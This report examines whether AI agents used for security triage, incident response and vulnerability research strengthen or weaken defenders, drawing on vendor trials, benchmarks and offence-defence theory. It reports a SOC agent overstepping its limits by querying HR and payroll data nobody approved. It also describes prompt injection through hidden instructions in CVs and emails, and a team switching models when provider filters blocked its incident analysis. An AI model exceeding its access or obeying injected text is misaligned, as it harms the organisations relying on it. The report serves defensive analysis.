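# Do AI agents in cyber defence add weaknesses faster than they add strength?

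## What AI agents do in cyber defence and what they depend on

Cyber defence is the work of keeping intruders out of an organisation's computers, detecting those who get in, and clearing up afterwards. For most of its history, software collected records and raised alarms, and people judged what they meant. Security companies now sell AI agents that take over part of that judgement. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and credentials so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Agents are appealing because security teams are short of people and attacks can come at any hour. The worry is that an agent is one more piece of software inside the organisation's systems, and an unusual one because it reads text that attackers wrote and sometimes follows it as an instruction.

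### Three jobs

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack. Its software raises far more alerts than the team can investigate properly, and most are false alarms. Triage means deciding which alerts are real and urgent. Traditionally, a junior analyst does this by hand, opening each alert, searching the logs and looking up the suspicious address before closing the alert or passing it to a more senior analyst. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* gives Microsoft's figures for one common type of alert, emails that employees report as phishing (fake messages meant to steal a password or plant malicious software). About 90 percent of these reports are harmless, and an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that one is. Microsoft says its agent for the same job sorts thousands of reports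 a day, typically within 15 minutes of detection.

That agent reads the reported email and basic security data. Microsoft asks customers to give it read access to these and permission to manage alerts, and little else. The agent closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves incidents it judges to be real open for an analyst. Those permissions don't let it lock an account or delete a file, but few people will look again at an alert it has closed. Research has lagged behind the products. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), published in October, still calls the use of agents for first-level triage largely underexplored.

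Incident response is investigating, containing and recovering from an intrusion. In the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), it begins once a team has confirmed an intrusion. Responders then use logs to work out what the intruder touched, decide which machines to cut off and change the stolen passwords. In July 2026, an AI-driven attacker broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the attacker was a combination of OpenAI's models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team ran agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours, rather than the usual days. The agents in that analysis read the log and reported their findings, but other agents can also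 trigger containment.

Vulnerability research is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use. A specialist reads the code and tries to break it, or runs a scanner that looks for known bad patterns. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes two scenarios in which an AI tool helps. In the first, a developer submits a change that stores whatever a user types without checking it. The code breaks no obvious rule, so a traditional check would probably pass it. The AI tool reads each change as it comes in and flags the problem, and the developer fixes it before release. In the second, the tool reads an entire network's layout, accounts and known flaws, and works out how several minor weaknesses combine into a serious one.

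The tool makes no changes in either scenario, though a customer could let it write the fix as well. It needs access to a lot of information. A list of an organisation's unfixed flaws that shows how to combine them into working attacks is about the most useful document an intruder could steal. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that identifying flaws does not by itself improve security. Someone has to fix them and get the fixes installed.

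### One alert, from log entry to containment

Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment, and a legitimate Windows utility on the laptop starts fetching a file from an address that nobody in the company has contacted before. Software on the laptop logs this, and a detection rule matches the log entry and raises an alert, all without needing a language model.

In Google's security product, an agent then investigates the alert. By default it waits five minutes so that late log entries can arrive. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* explains that the agent then checks the alert's basic details and stops if it rates the risk as low. Otherwise it looks up the file and the address in Google's threat databases, checks when the company's systems first saw them, and rebuilds the chain of programs that led to the download. It plans and runs further searches based on what it finds.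 The investigation takes 60 seconds on average. The agent returns a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps, but doesn't change anything itself.

Whether the agent acts on its verdict depends on how the customer has configured it. Google's *Agentic Automation* shows how to connect the verdict to a playbook, which is a prepared sequence of response steps. In Google's example, a "true positive" leads straight to steps such as isolating the machine or blocking the user. A "false positive" closes the alert if confidence is high and goes to an analyst if confidence is medium or low. The example therefore requires high confidence to close an alert but not to isolate a machine. A customer can add a confidence threshold for isolation or require a person to approve it, as official guidance advises for high-impact actions. The same agent can therefore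 be an adviser in one company and in effect the decision-maker in another, and outsiders can't easily tell which role it has.

A real case closely resembles the last step of the invented one. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Microsoft's software isolated the compromised device 128 seconds after first detecting the attack, without any action by an analyst. Correlating alerts and choosing a response took about 102 of those seconds, and the isolation itself took 12. Microsoft sets a time limit on such isolation, and a human operator can lift it.

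This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the "AI-driven correlation" the vendor credits need not involve a language model. Microsoft introduced automatic containment in 2023, so systems that disconnect machines without human approval are older than today's agents. A language model reading free text can now supply the verdict that triggers containment, which is new.

### What the agents depend on

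An exploitable dependency is something a defender relies on that can fail, be withdrawn or be manipulated by an attacker. The most unusual one for security agents is text that attackers write.

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, which the system then treats as commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model does. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely. Databases once had a similar problem, with attackers typing commands into web forms, and programmers solved it by making the database treat form entries strictly as data. A language model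 has no such division, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training and filters make an attack harder, but he thinks designers should assume that some attacks will work and limit what the system can do when one does.

He recommends that while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges (what an account or agent is permitted to see and change). Most businesses could follow this rule by keeping strangers' emails away from their more powerful agents. The rule is awkward for a SOC, because a phishing triage agent exists to read strangers' emails. On a strict reading, the agent would have no privileges, since a phisher has none, and it couldn't even close an alert. The same problem affects SOC agents that summarise log entries and ticket notes, since attackers can plant text in those too. Any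 triage agent that acts on its own verdict breaks the rule to some extent, and the practical issue is how far.

An attacker may not need hidden instructions. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes attackers who set off high-confidence detections so that the automated defence, working as designed, shuts the organisation out of its own systems.

The damage a successful manipulation can do depends on the agent's credentials. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An agent's access also tends to grow without any attacker. In *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, Patel (2025) describes a large financial firm whose agent, while investigating a phishing email, queried HR and payroll data to gather "full employee context". The firm had given the agent a vague instruction and an account with broad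 access. Nobody had approved the queries, and an audit caught them later. Patel doesn't name the firm, so the story is only an illustration, but he describes a believable mechanism in which a team grants wide access for a trial, the trial becomes routine, and nobody goes back to reduce the access.

Agents also depend on connected tools and the companies that supply them. When an agent can search the web, query outside databases and store notes for later, the Australian Signals Directorate counts each of those components as part of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could enter or influence a system. Models and datasets from third parties can also be compromised before they arrive, and the buyer has few ways to inspect them.

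Defenders who use AI agents depend on model providers, and they can lose access to a model even when no attacker is involved. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Earlier that month it had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes a former White House cyber official who said companies with access were using it to find flaws and test defensive workflows. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration asking it to lift the ban. Bove (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. A research project can tolerate an interruption of about two weeks, but one that long would be disastrous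 for defenders in the middle of an intrusion.

A provider's usage rules can have the same effect even when the service is working. When Hugging Face's responders began analysing their logs, they sent the attacker's commands to commercial models, including Anthropic's. Safety filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. This removes the dependence on a provider's rules, but the defender must then find the hardware and establish that the model can be trusted.

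Lastly, agents depend on the staff who check their work. An analyst who has approved two hundred correct verdicts in a row will probably not read the next one very closely, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists both over-reliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. Staff can also lose their skills, which happens more slowly and is harder to notice. The usual fallback when an agent fails is for people to do the work by hand, which is only possible if they still know how. If agents do all the first-level triage, it is unclear where future senior analysts will learn these skills.

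### Three questions that people run together

This report is about whether defenders make themselves weaker or stronger by using AI agents for their own work. People arguing about AI and security often confuse this with two other questions, whose answers don't settle it. The first is whether AI helps attackers in general. The US National Academies' consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that it does in the near term, because attackers' work is easier to speed up than defenders'. The second is whether any business that uses agents takes on risk. It does. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes how a phishing email could cause an ordinary email assistant to download malware.

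Whether AI improves defence and whether it helps defenders more than attackers are separate questions that are easy to confuse. In an expert survey that Cybersecurity Dive reported, more than eight in ten respondents said AI would very likely improve every defensive capability they were asked about, and 57 percent said it was currently helping attackers more than defenders. These findings are compatible because defenders can gain from agents and still lose ground overall if attackers gain more.

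If attackers are getting faster regardless of what defenders do, a SOC that refuses agents will be less secure than it was last year. The fair comparison is therefore between a team with agents and the same team without them, facing the same attackers. The National Academies expect going without agents to become steadily more dangerous, but warn in the same document that hurried deployment may create new vulnerabilities in the systems meant to improve security.

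Evidence about ordinary business agents partly applies to security agents. Both are language models that read untrusted text, so they share the same underlying weakness. But security agents encounter hostile text more often, and what they can see and switch off is usually more sensitive. A breach through a sales chatbot therefore shows that an attack method works, but not how often it works against a security operations centre.

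### What "faster" could mean

"Faster" most naturally compares new weaknesses with new capability over the same period, but comparing amounts can give a different answer from comparing growth rates. In an invented example, a group of companies' agents stop 100 intrusions and let in 5 in one year, then stop 120 and let in 15 the next year, after wider deployment. Weaknesses have tripled while strength has grown by a fifth, but the companies are better off than before because the agents stopped 20 more intrusions and let in 10 more. For a team deciding whether to extend its agents, the added amounts matter more than the growth rates, though if those rates persist, added weaknesses could exceed added strength in later years.

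Nobody publishes real values for these numbers, and they would be hard to measure. Counting prevented intrusions means guessing what would otherwise have happened. A weakness that no attacker has used yet doesn't show up in any count. Intrusions also differ so much in severity that a total means little without weighting.

Vendors mostly publish figures on speed and volume. Google has disclosed how many alerts its agent handles and how much time it saves, but TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that the announcement gave no false-positive rates. Microsoft reports 99 percent precision for its automatic isolation, meaning that about 99 of every 100 decisions to isolate should be correct. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses or how well it resists deliberate attempts to trigger it.

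*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that testing what a model can do measures only part of the risk, because risk also depends on how often people use the capability and how much harm follows. The paper is about attackers' use of AI, but the point applies equally to laboratory tests in which researchers trick a defender's agent. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive tasks, or for tracking how that changes over time.

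## Theoretical arguments about who gains

Because there are so few measurements, most arguments about AI and cyber defence rely on reasoning about how attackers and defenders work. Researchers use the term offence–defence balance for whether a given investment helps attackers or defenders more. A SOC can't use a theory of this balance to decide whether to switch on an agent, but it can use one to see what the decision depends on. Some premises of these theories can now be checked against events.

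### Why attackers may gain first

The National Academies note that defenders have to protect every machine and account all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. The Academies expect AI to make this imbalance worse in the near term because it can shorten attackers' work more easily than defenders'. One person with a model can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and compose a convincing email in fewer steps and with less expertise. Defenders' work is harder to shorten because they have to check alerts, agree on a response with other teams and repair systems without breaking them.

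Suppose an attacker needs ten days to prepare an attack, eight of them for research and coding, and a defender needs thirty days to close a flaw, two of them for finding it. AI that made research, coding and flaw-finding ten times faster would cut the attacker's time to under three days. The defender would still need more than 28, because most of that time goes on testing the fix, agreeing when to restart the system and waiting for suppliers.

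Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, reviewed 183 papers and reports and found a similar pattern. Attackers were already using AI widely to deceive people, while defenders were using it mainly to test systems and detect attacks. The team found no work specifically on using AI to deploy fixes. They also argue that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools. An attacker can rerun an agent that fails nine times in ten, but a defender whose agent is wrong one time in ten will interrupt the business or miss an intruder.

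That is mostly right, but failure can hurt attackers too. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that a failed attack can expose the attacker's methods and servers, and that defenders share what they learn.

Potter and colleagues also asked experts to rate the future balance from 0 (only attackers benefit from AI) to 100 (only defenders do). The average was 34.2 for two years ahead, 43.6 for five and 49.8 for ten. Only 34 people, recruited through professional contacts, completed the survey. About 29 percent expected AI to favour defenders even within two years. The ten-year answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, so the average near 50 probably reflects disagreement more than a shared forecast of parity.

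Events have supported the claim that attackers' capabilities are advancing quickly. Anthropic's Mythos model appeared while the National Academies report was still being written, one of its authors recalled in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026). A month after the report was published, AI models broke into Hugging Face. But Hugging Face analysed its logs quickly, which showed that some defensive work speeds up too. Reading and sorting evidence seems to speed up about as readily as attackers' research does, while coordination stays slow.

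### Why defenders may gain later

The National Academies think AI could favour defenders in the longer run, because defenders can see inside their own systems. Many organisations check their security at intervals. If a company hires testers every January, a mistake made in February can go unnoticed for eleven months. AI could check each change as it happens against a continuously updated picture of the whole network, which an outsider would find hard to copy. It could then pass what it finds straight to the systems that detect attacks and install fixes.

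According to Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers gain if overall investment is low and defenders gain if it is high. This is because any fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can eventually find them all.

In a toy calculation, improving both sides' tools equally first raises and then lowers the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. On average, the attacker then finds 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender has missed. That is 9 flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 again when p is 0.9.

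This assumes that defenders fix everything they find. If they fix only 60 percent, the attacker has about 9 usable flaws when p is 0.1, 35 when it is 0.5 and 41 when it is 0.9, so the late improvement for defenders disappears. In real software, new features and even bug fixes can also introduce new flaws, as Murphy and Stone note. The long-run case therefore depends much more on how quickly defenders fix software than on how well their agents search it.

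Defenders can see their own systems, but often they don't look. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once ran the US National Security Agency's offensive hacking team, on the networks it targeted: "We know the technologies that are actually in use in that network." Joyce said the owners knew what they had intended to use. An agent could show defenders what is actually in use, but only with access to nearly everything, which would make it an attractive target to steal or manipulate. The same permissions would therefore create both the long-run advantage that the National Academies describe and the weakness that worries critics of security agents.

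Nobody has a good estimate of how long the attackers' advantage might last. In Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Paul England, a National Academies author, says the main task is to "shorten the interval between these two regimes", but he gives no dates.

### Nine arguments on each side

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments from earlier literature that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, and asked how AI might change them. The arguments for defenders are that they design the systems they defend, can build in resilience, can watch their networks, can install powerful computers and outnumber attackers, and that attackers must get through every layer of defence, need time, risk retaliation and are usually breaking the law. The arguments for attackers are that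 they need only one success, choose their victims, timing and goals, and can find targets easily, and that defenders must keep systems running, have more bureaucracy, repeat the same mistakes and depend on shared components. Lohn doesn't try to add these up, and concludes that the subject has too many sides for a single answer.

The argument that attackers must get through every layer is compatible with the argument that they need only one success, because an attacker has to beat all the layers in one campaign but can run many campaigns. If one campaign in a thousand succeeds, 100 independent campaigns give the attacker about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 give a 63 percent chance. A defender facing ten times as many campaigns has to make each one about ten times less likely to succeed to keep the overall risk the same. But each extra campaign also gives the defender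 another chance to catch the attacker.

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) argued that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with newly discovered flaws. They could then use their control over their own systems to slow attackers, for example by locking accounts after wrong passwords or requiring a person to approve mass deletions. He also called layered defences promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers.

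Lohn was much more pessimistic by December. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an op-ed in which he describes layered defence as breaking down against adaptive attackers operating at scale. An op-ed is not a measurement, but it shows that within seven months Lohn had lost some confidence in his own premise, one of the main ones on the defenders' side.

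Lohn's case that defenders have an advantage in computing power also looks weaker for agents. He argues that defenders can run large models on their own hardware, while an intruder must use a small model on the victim's machine or send data out and risk detection. His example is an attacker who wants to scan a gigabyte of software, but an intruding agent may only need to send out file listings and command results, which are far smaller and easier to hide.

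The argument about reliability has held up better. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded airlines, with no attacker involved. Defensive software often has the power to cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. Lohn adds that an attacker who can manipulate a defensive agent may be able to make it do the damage.

### Three reasons the balance could tip

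The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. Potter and colleagues concluded within weeks that it was helping attackers more. They probably differed because CNAS included the older automated tools that have long helped defenders handle large volumes of data, while Potter and colleagues looked at language models and similar recent systems. Security agents belong to the newer group, so the record of the older tools is weak evidence about them.

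CNAS gives three reasons why the balance could now tip towards attackers. The most original is the cost of running the best models. Suppose a thorough AI search of one system for weaknesses costs $50. A company with 10,000 systems would pay $500,000 to search them all, while an attacker could search twenty promising ones for $1,000. This is a real problem for software and settings unique to one company, but it matters less for widely used software, because one defender's search can protect every other user who installs the fix.

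CNAS's second reason is that AI could eventually carry out whole attacks without human involvement. CNAS wrote this in September 2025, and the Hugging Face intrusion ten months later supports the technical premise. CNAS also expected such attacks to become more useful in war, because sophisticated operations currently take months of planning. A break-in at one technology company provides little evidence about their usefulness in war.

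The last reason is again reliability, with the added point that attackers who don't mind collateral damage can deploy unreliable AI sooner. Several of these authors make versions of this argument, but Murphy and Stone cite Lohn, and the National Academies cite Potter and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent findings would be.

### Organisations that relied on being left alone

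Murphy and Stone think many defenders won't respond to a growing threat, though most theories of the balance between attack and defence assume they will. They write about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and struggle with basic precautions. They cite UK government survey figures showing that only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and only 32 percent had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

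Such firms have often been safe because they weren't worth attacking. Suppose a criminal expects to make $4,000 from attacking a small manufacturer, but the skilled labour costs $10,000. The manufacturer is safe without spending anything on security. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable although nothing about the manufacturer has changed. Murphy and Stone also argue that AI will help attackers turn flaws into working attacks sooner, so catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough.

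Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI becomes widely available, small firms could protect themselves as well as large ones do, and might even be harder to attack because they have fewer systems. However, two-factor authentication doesn't require expert-level AI, so a firm that hasn't turned it on probably isn't held back by a lack of better tools. Small firms seem more likely to benefit if their suppliers build agents into products and switch them on by default, but they would then depend on those suppliers and have nobody in-house to check the agents' work.

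### A break-even model

A simple model can connect these arguments to a team's decision about adopting an agent. It is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

Unaided staff catch a share h of intrusions. With an agent they catch a share a, as long as nobody manipulates it. A share m of attackers try to manipulate the agent, and they succeed at rate s. Assume that a successful manipulation hides the intrusion completely. Adopting the agent then improves detection if:

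a(1 − ms) > h

With h = 0.60 and a = 0.80, the threshold is ms = 0.25, so the team catches more intrusions with the agent as long as attackers successfully manipulate it in fewer than a quarter of intrusions. If half of all attackers try, the team does worse with the agent than alone only if more than half of those attempts succeed.

The threshold of 0.25 is high because it rests on the assumption of a very good agent. If the agent raises the catch rate only from 0.60 to 0.65, the threshold falls to about 0.08. Human checks can raise the threshold. If staff still catch 20 percent of the intrusions that a manipulated agent has hidden, the original threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.33. A team loses this protection if it stops checking or forgets how to check.

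The model omits the loss when an attacker abuses the agent's own privilege. Count the damage that catching an ordinary intrusion prevents as 1, and let k be the extra damage from each successful manipulation, on the same scale. Adoption is then worthwhile if:

a(1 − ms) − k × ms > h

The threshold for ms becomes (a − h) / (a + k). It falls as k rises, as these examples show for h = 0.60 and a = 0.80:

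| What a manipulated agent could do | Extra damage k | Threshold for ms |
|---|---|---|
| Give bad advice only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reveal some sensitive records | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Lock accounts and isolate machines | 1 | 0.11 |
| Change settings across the company | 3 | 0.05 |

An agent that can act therefore needs a lower threshold than one that only advises, if both are equally good at detection. Fooling either one lets an intrusion go undetected, but fooling the agent that can act also lets the attacker use its powers. Real advisers rarely have a k of exactly zero, since they usually hold credentials for reading data.

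Automatic containment can also help by stopping some intrusions sooner. If this makes each catch worth 25 percent more, the threshold for an agent with k = 1 rises from 0.11 to 0.20, still below the adviser's 0.25. The agent's threshold reaches the adviser's only if k is 0.6 or less. A time limit on isolation or a rule that protects critical machines lowers k while keeping most of the speed, so even a team that wants automatic response has reason to use such limits.

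The model probably still overstates the benefit of agents that act. It counts only manipulation that accompanies an intrusion, but someone who just wants to cause disruption might trigger the agent's defences without getting inside. It also ignores mistakes the agent makes without being manipulated. However, it also omits a benefit, the staff time that an agent frees.

### What theory can't settle

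None of these arguments establishes the values of h, a, m, s or k, and all five can change. Attackers have little reason to study defenders' agents while few organisations use them, so m may start low and rise with adoption. Better training could reduce s, but Lohn warns that more capable models have historically been easier to deceive, because they accept more complex inputs and so give an attacker more places to hide. Experiments on manipulation can measure s for particular agents, but they can't show how many real attackers will try. The value of k tends to grow whenever a team gives its agent another permission.

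Faster attackers could strengthen or weaken the case for agents. If they reduce the unaided catch rate from 0.60 to 0.40 and the agent's catch rate stays at 0.80, the detection threshold doubles to 0.50. If the agent's catch rate also falls, to 0.50, the threshold drops to 0.20. The National Academies expect that going without agents will become more dangerous, which fits the first case but doesn't rule out the second.

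An average value of ms can also hide a risk that matters to governments. If thousands of organisations buy the same agent and it behaves the same way everywhere, one successful manipulation may work against all of them, so ms could be close to zero for years and then very high for a week. Lohn suggests that developers could vary how their agents behave to reduce such shared weaknesses.

These quantities are hard to estimate even from past attacks. CNAS (2026) notes that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. A security team can estimate h from its own records, a from a trial and s by attacking its own agent. It would still have to guess m, since a successful manipulation may leave only an alert marked as harmless.

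## Experiments on what AI adds to defence

Trials that compare analysts with and without AI come closest to measuring how much an agent raises a team's catch rate. Few exist, and the product's vendor ran or supported most of them. Analysts in these trials were generally faster and more accurate with AI. Microsoft's 2025 trial of a phishing agent is the most useful, because Microsoft also measured what analysts do when the AI is wrong.

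### Analysts with and without AI

Microsoft ran an early trial of its own product, Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts and suggests responses. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) recruited outside participants and gave half of them the assistant. All participants were asked to summarise an incident, analyse a script, write a report and work out how to respond. Beginners' answers were 44 percent more accurate with the assistant, and they worked 26 percent faster, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Microsoft reported that experienced professionals using the assistant were 12 percent more accurate at script analysis and included 49 percent more facts in their incident summaries, though more facts don't always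 make a summary better.

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, also written for Microsoft, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied working SOCs, where, unlike in a laboratory, tasks vary and people are interrupted. They matched 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't, and compared how the time to close an incident changed in each group. The data covered 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024. In the third month after adoption, closing times were about 30 percent shorter than expected from the comparison group's record. The estimated effects for the first two months were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

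The third-month result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). When the researchers tried five variations of their method, the estimate stayed between 23 and 32 percent, but the p-value rose above 0.05 in four of them. They don't claim to have shown causation, since a SOC with a bigger budget might buy Copilot and hire more analysts in the same month. The main analysis also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to close, which probably excludes many serious ones. Closing time measures only speed, so an analyst who wrongly dismisses a real intrusion in five minutes improves the average.

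The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran a trial of an agent made by the company Dropzone AI. According to Business Wire, the researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the agent in July and August 2025. In the Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), assisted analysts finished 45 to 61 percent faster and were 22 to 29 percent more accurate. The unaided analysts' reports also lost 27 percent of their detail as the study went on, while the assisted analysts' reports didn't, so part of the benefit may be that people with an agent tire less.

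Dropzone AI supported the project as a corporate member of the Alliance. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the Alliance said that its own analysts interpreted the data and that the company did not influence the findings. A more important limit is that participants investigated only escalated alerts, where a person has to validate a malicious finding (study quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, 2025). The study therefore provides little evidence about filtering out harmless alerts, which is most of a SOC's work.

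Microsoft found gains of similar size in preventive work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports that administrators who manage sign-in rules were 48 percent more accurate and 43 percent faster with the company's agent. Accuracy more than tripled on a task that involved spotting missing baseline rules, which people tend to do badly because it means checking all the existing ones.

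Research from 2026 is thinner. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a large university's SOC, where they built an AI companion and watched analysts use it on live tickets. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the companion helped. But it found that triage depends on local knowledge of the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts. The outside participants in Microsoft's Copilot trial had none. A company's own staff would probably do better unaided than those participants did, and would gain less from the AI.

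### When the agent is wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's agent for sorting reported emails. Bono gave each of 167 outside analysts a queue of 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked unaided. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the suspected phishing at the front of the queue. A third group got the same order without knowing that an AI had produced it, which let Bono separate the value of the ordering from the value of the explanations.

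The agent normally closes the emails it judges harmless, so Bono calculated what the experiment implied for analysts who see only the rest. On the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes, analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as unaided analysts. The factor falls to 3.1 in a more pessimistic scenario, in which the agent misses a fifth of malicious emails, a fifth of its alarms are false, and malicious emails are more common. In both cases, about 83 percent of the gain comes from not having to read the emails the agent has closed.

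Unaided analysts caught 79 percent of malicious emails, but more than half of the emails they called malicious were harmless. With an error-free agent, analysts caught 88 percent. They missed the other 12 percent because they overruled the agent's correct verdicts, so requiring a person to confirm each alarm can let malicious emails through even when the agent is right.

To test what happens when the agent is wrong, Bono had to create the errors himself. He took malicious emails, changed the agent's verdict to "non-malicious" and attached a plausible explanation taken from a similar harmless email. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46 percent of these emails, while unaided analysts missed 17 percent. The assisted analysts had reason to trust the verdicts, because Bono had told them, in line with Microsoft's estimates, that about 95 percent of the agent's harmless verdicts were correct.

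Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared and may as well skip them. That is a defensible use of scarce time, but the assisted analysts still caught 54 percent of the emails the agent wrongly cleared. By his numbers, if the agent finds 80 percent of malicious emails, the team catches about 70 percent overall when analysts skip the emails it clears and about 81 percent when they review everything. A SOC that can't review everything could still check a random sample, which would at least show how often the agent wrongly clears an email.

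### Investigations without an analyst

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also test agents alone on fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), including co-authors at Microsoft, built one called *ExCyTIn-Bench* from the logs of a controlled Microsoft cloud environment. They used expert-written detection rules to map the connections between pieces of evidence in an attack, such as an alert, an account and an address. A language model then turned pairs of connected pieces into 7,542 questions, each giving one piece as background and asking for the other. An agent might be given an alert on a laptop and have to search 57 tables of logs to find which account the intruder used next.

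This is much closer to an analyst's work than a quiz about security facts, but every question has an answer somewhere in the logs. In a real SOC, the right conclusion is usually that nothing happened, so an agent that always finds a culprit would raise many false alarms.

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) covers two other jobs: interpreting records of what a malicious program did when run in isolation, and drawing conclusions from intelligence reports. The questions are multiple choice, often with several correct options. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains the two ways of scoring them. If the correct options are A and C and a model picks A, C and D, exact matching gives it zero. The more lenient score divides the number of correct picks by the number of options that are either correct or picked, which gives two thirds. The choice of scoring method matters because an extra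 wrong answer could mean isolating a healthy machine.

The malware questions can be up to 128,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The developers of the small models skipped that test because they had trained their models on at most 8,000 tokens at a time. If an organisation uses a small model to keep its logs in-house, the model may therefore be unable to process enough of them at once.

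Both benchmarks date from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the early scores would be a poor guide to current agents. Neither benchmark tests the most important decision for an agent with power to act, which is when to stop investigating and isolate something.

### Finding and fixing planted flaws

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the largest public test of AI that finds and fixes software flaws. Its AI Cyber Challenge began with 42 teams and ended in August 2025 with seven finalists. Each finalist had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model credits. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on widely used open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

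Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Older accounts of the final give 77 and 61 percent because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. After the final, the finalists also found 83 real flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

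DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the average cost at about $152 per task, where a task is any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw exists or a verdict on somebody else's bug report. The cost per patched flaw was much higher, at roughly $8,300, because the seven teams spent about $359,000 in total and patched 43 flaws. A single good system should cost less, since all seven teams were searching for the same flaws. Even $8,300 is well within what companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw, which DARPA puts at hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

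Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's data in *SoK*. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They found that about half of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63 in ideal conditions. The AI systems found 22 that fuzzing couldn't. The winner scored nearly 80 percent more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running after close competitors' systems had stopped working. A security team would want to know about such failures before relying on one of these systems during an intrusion.

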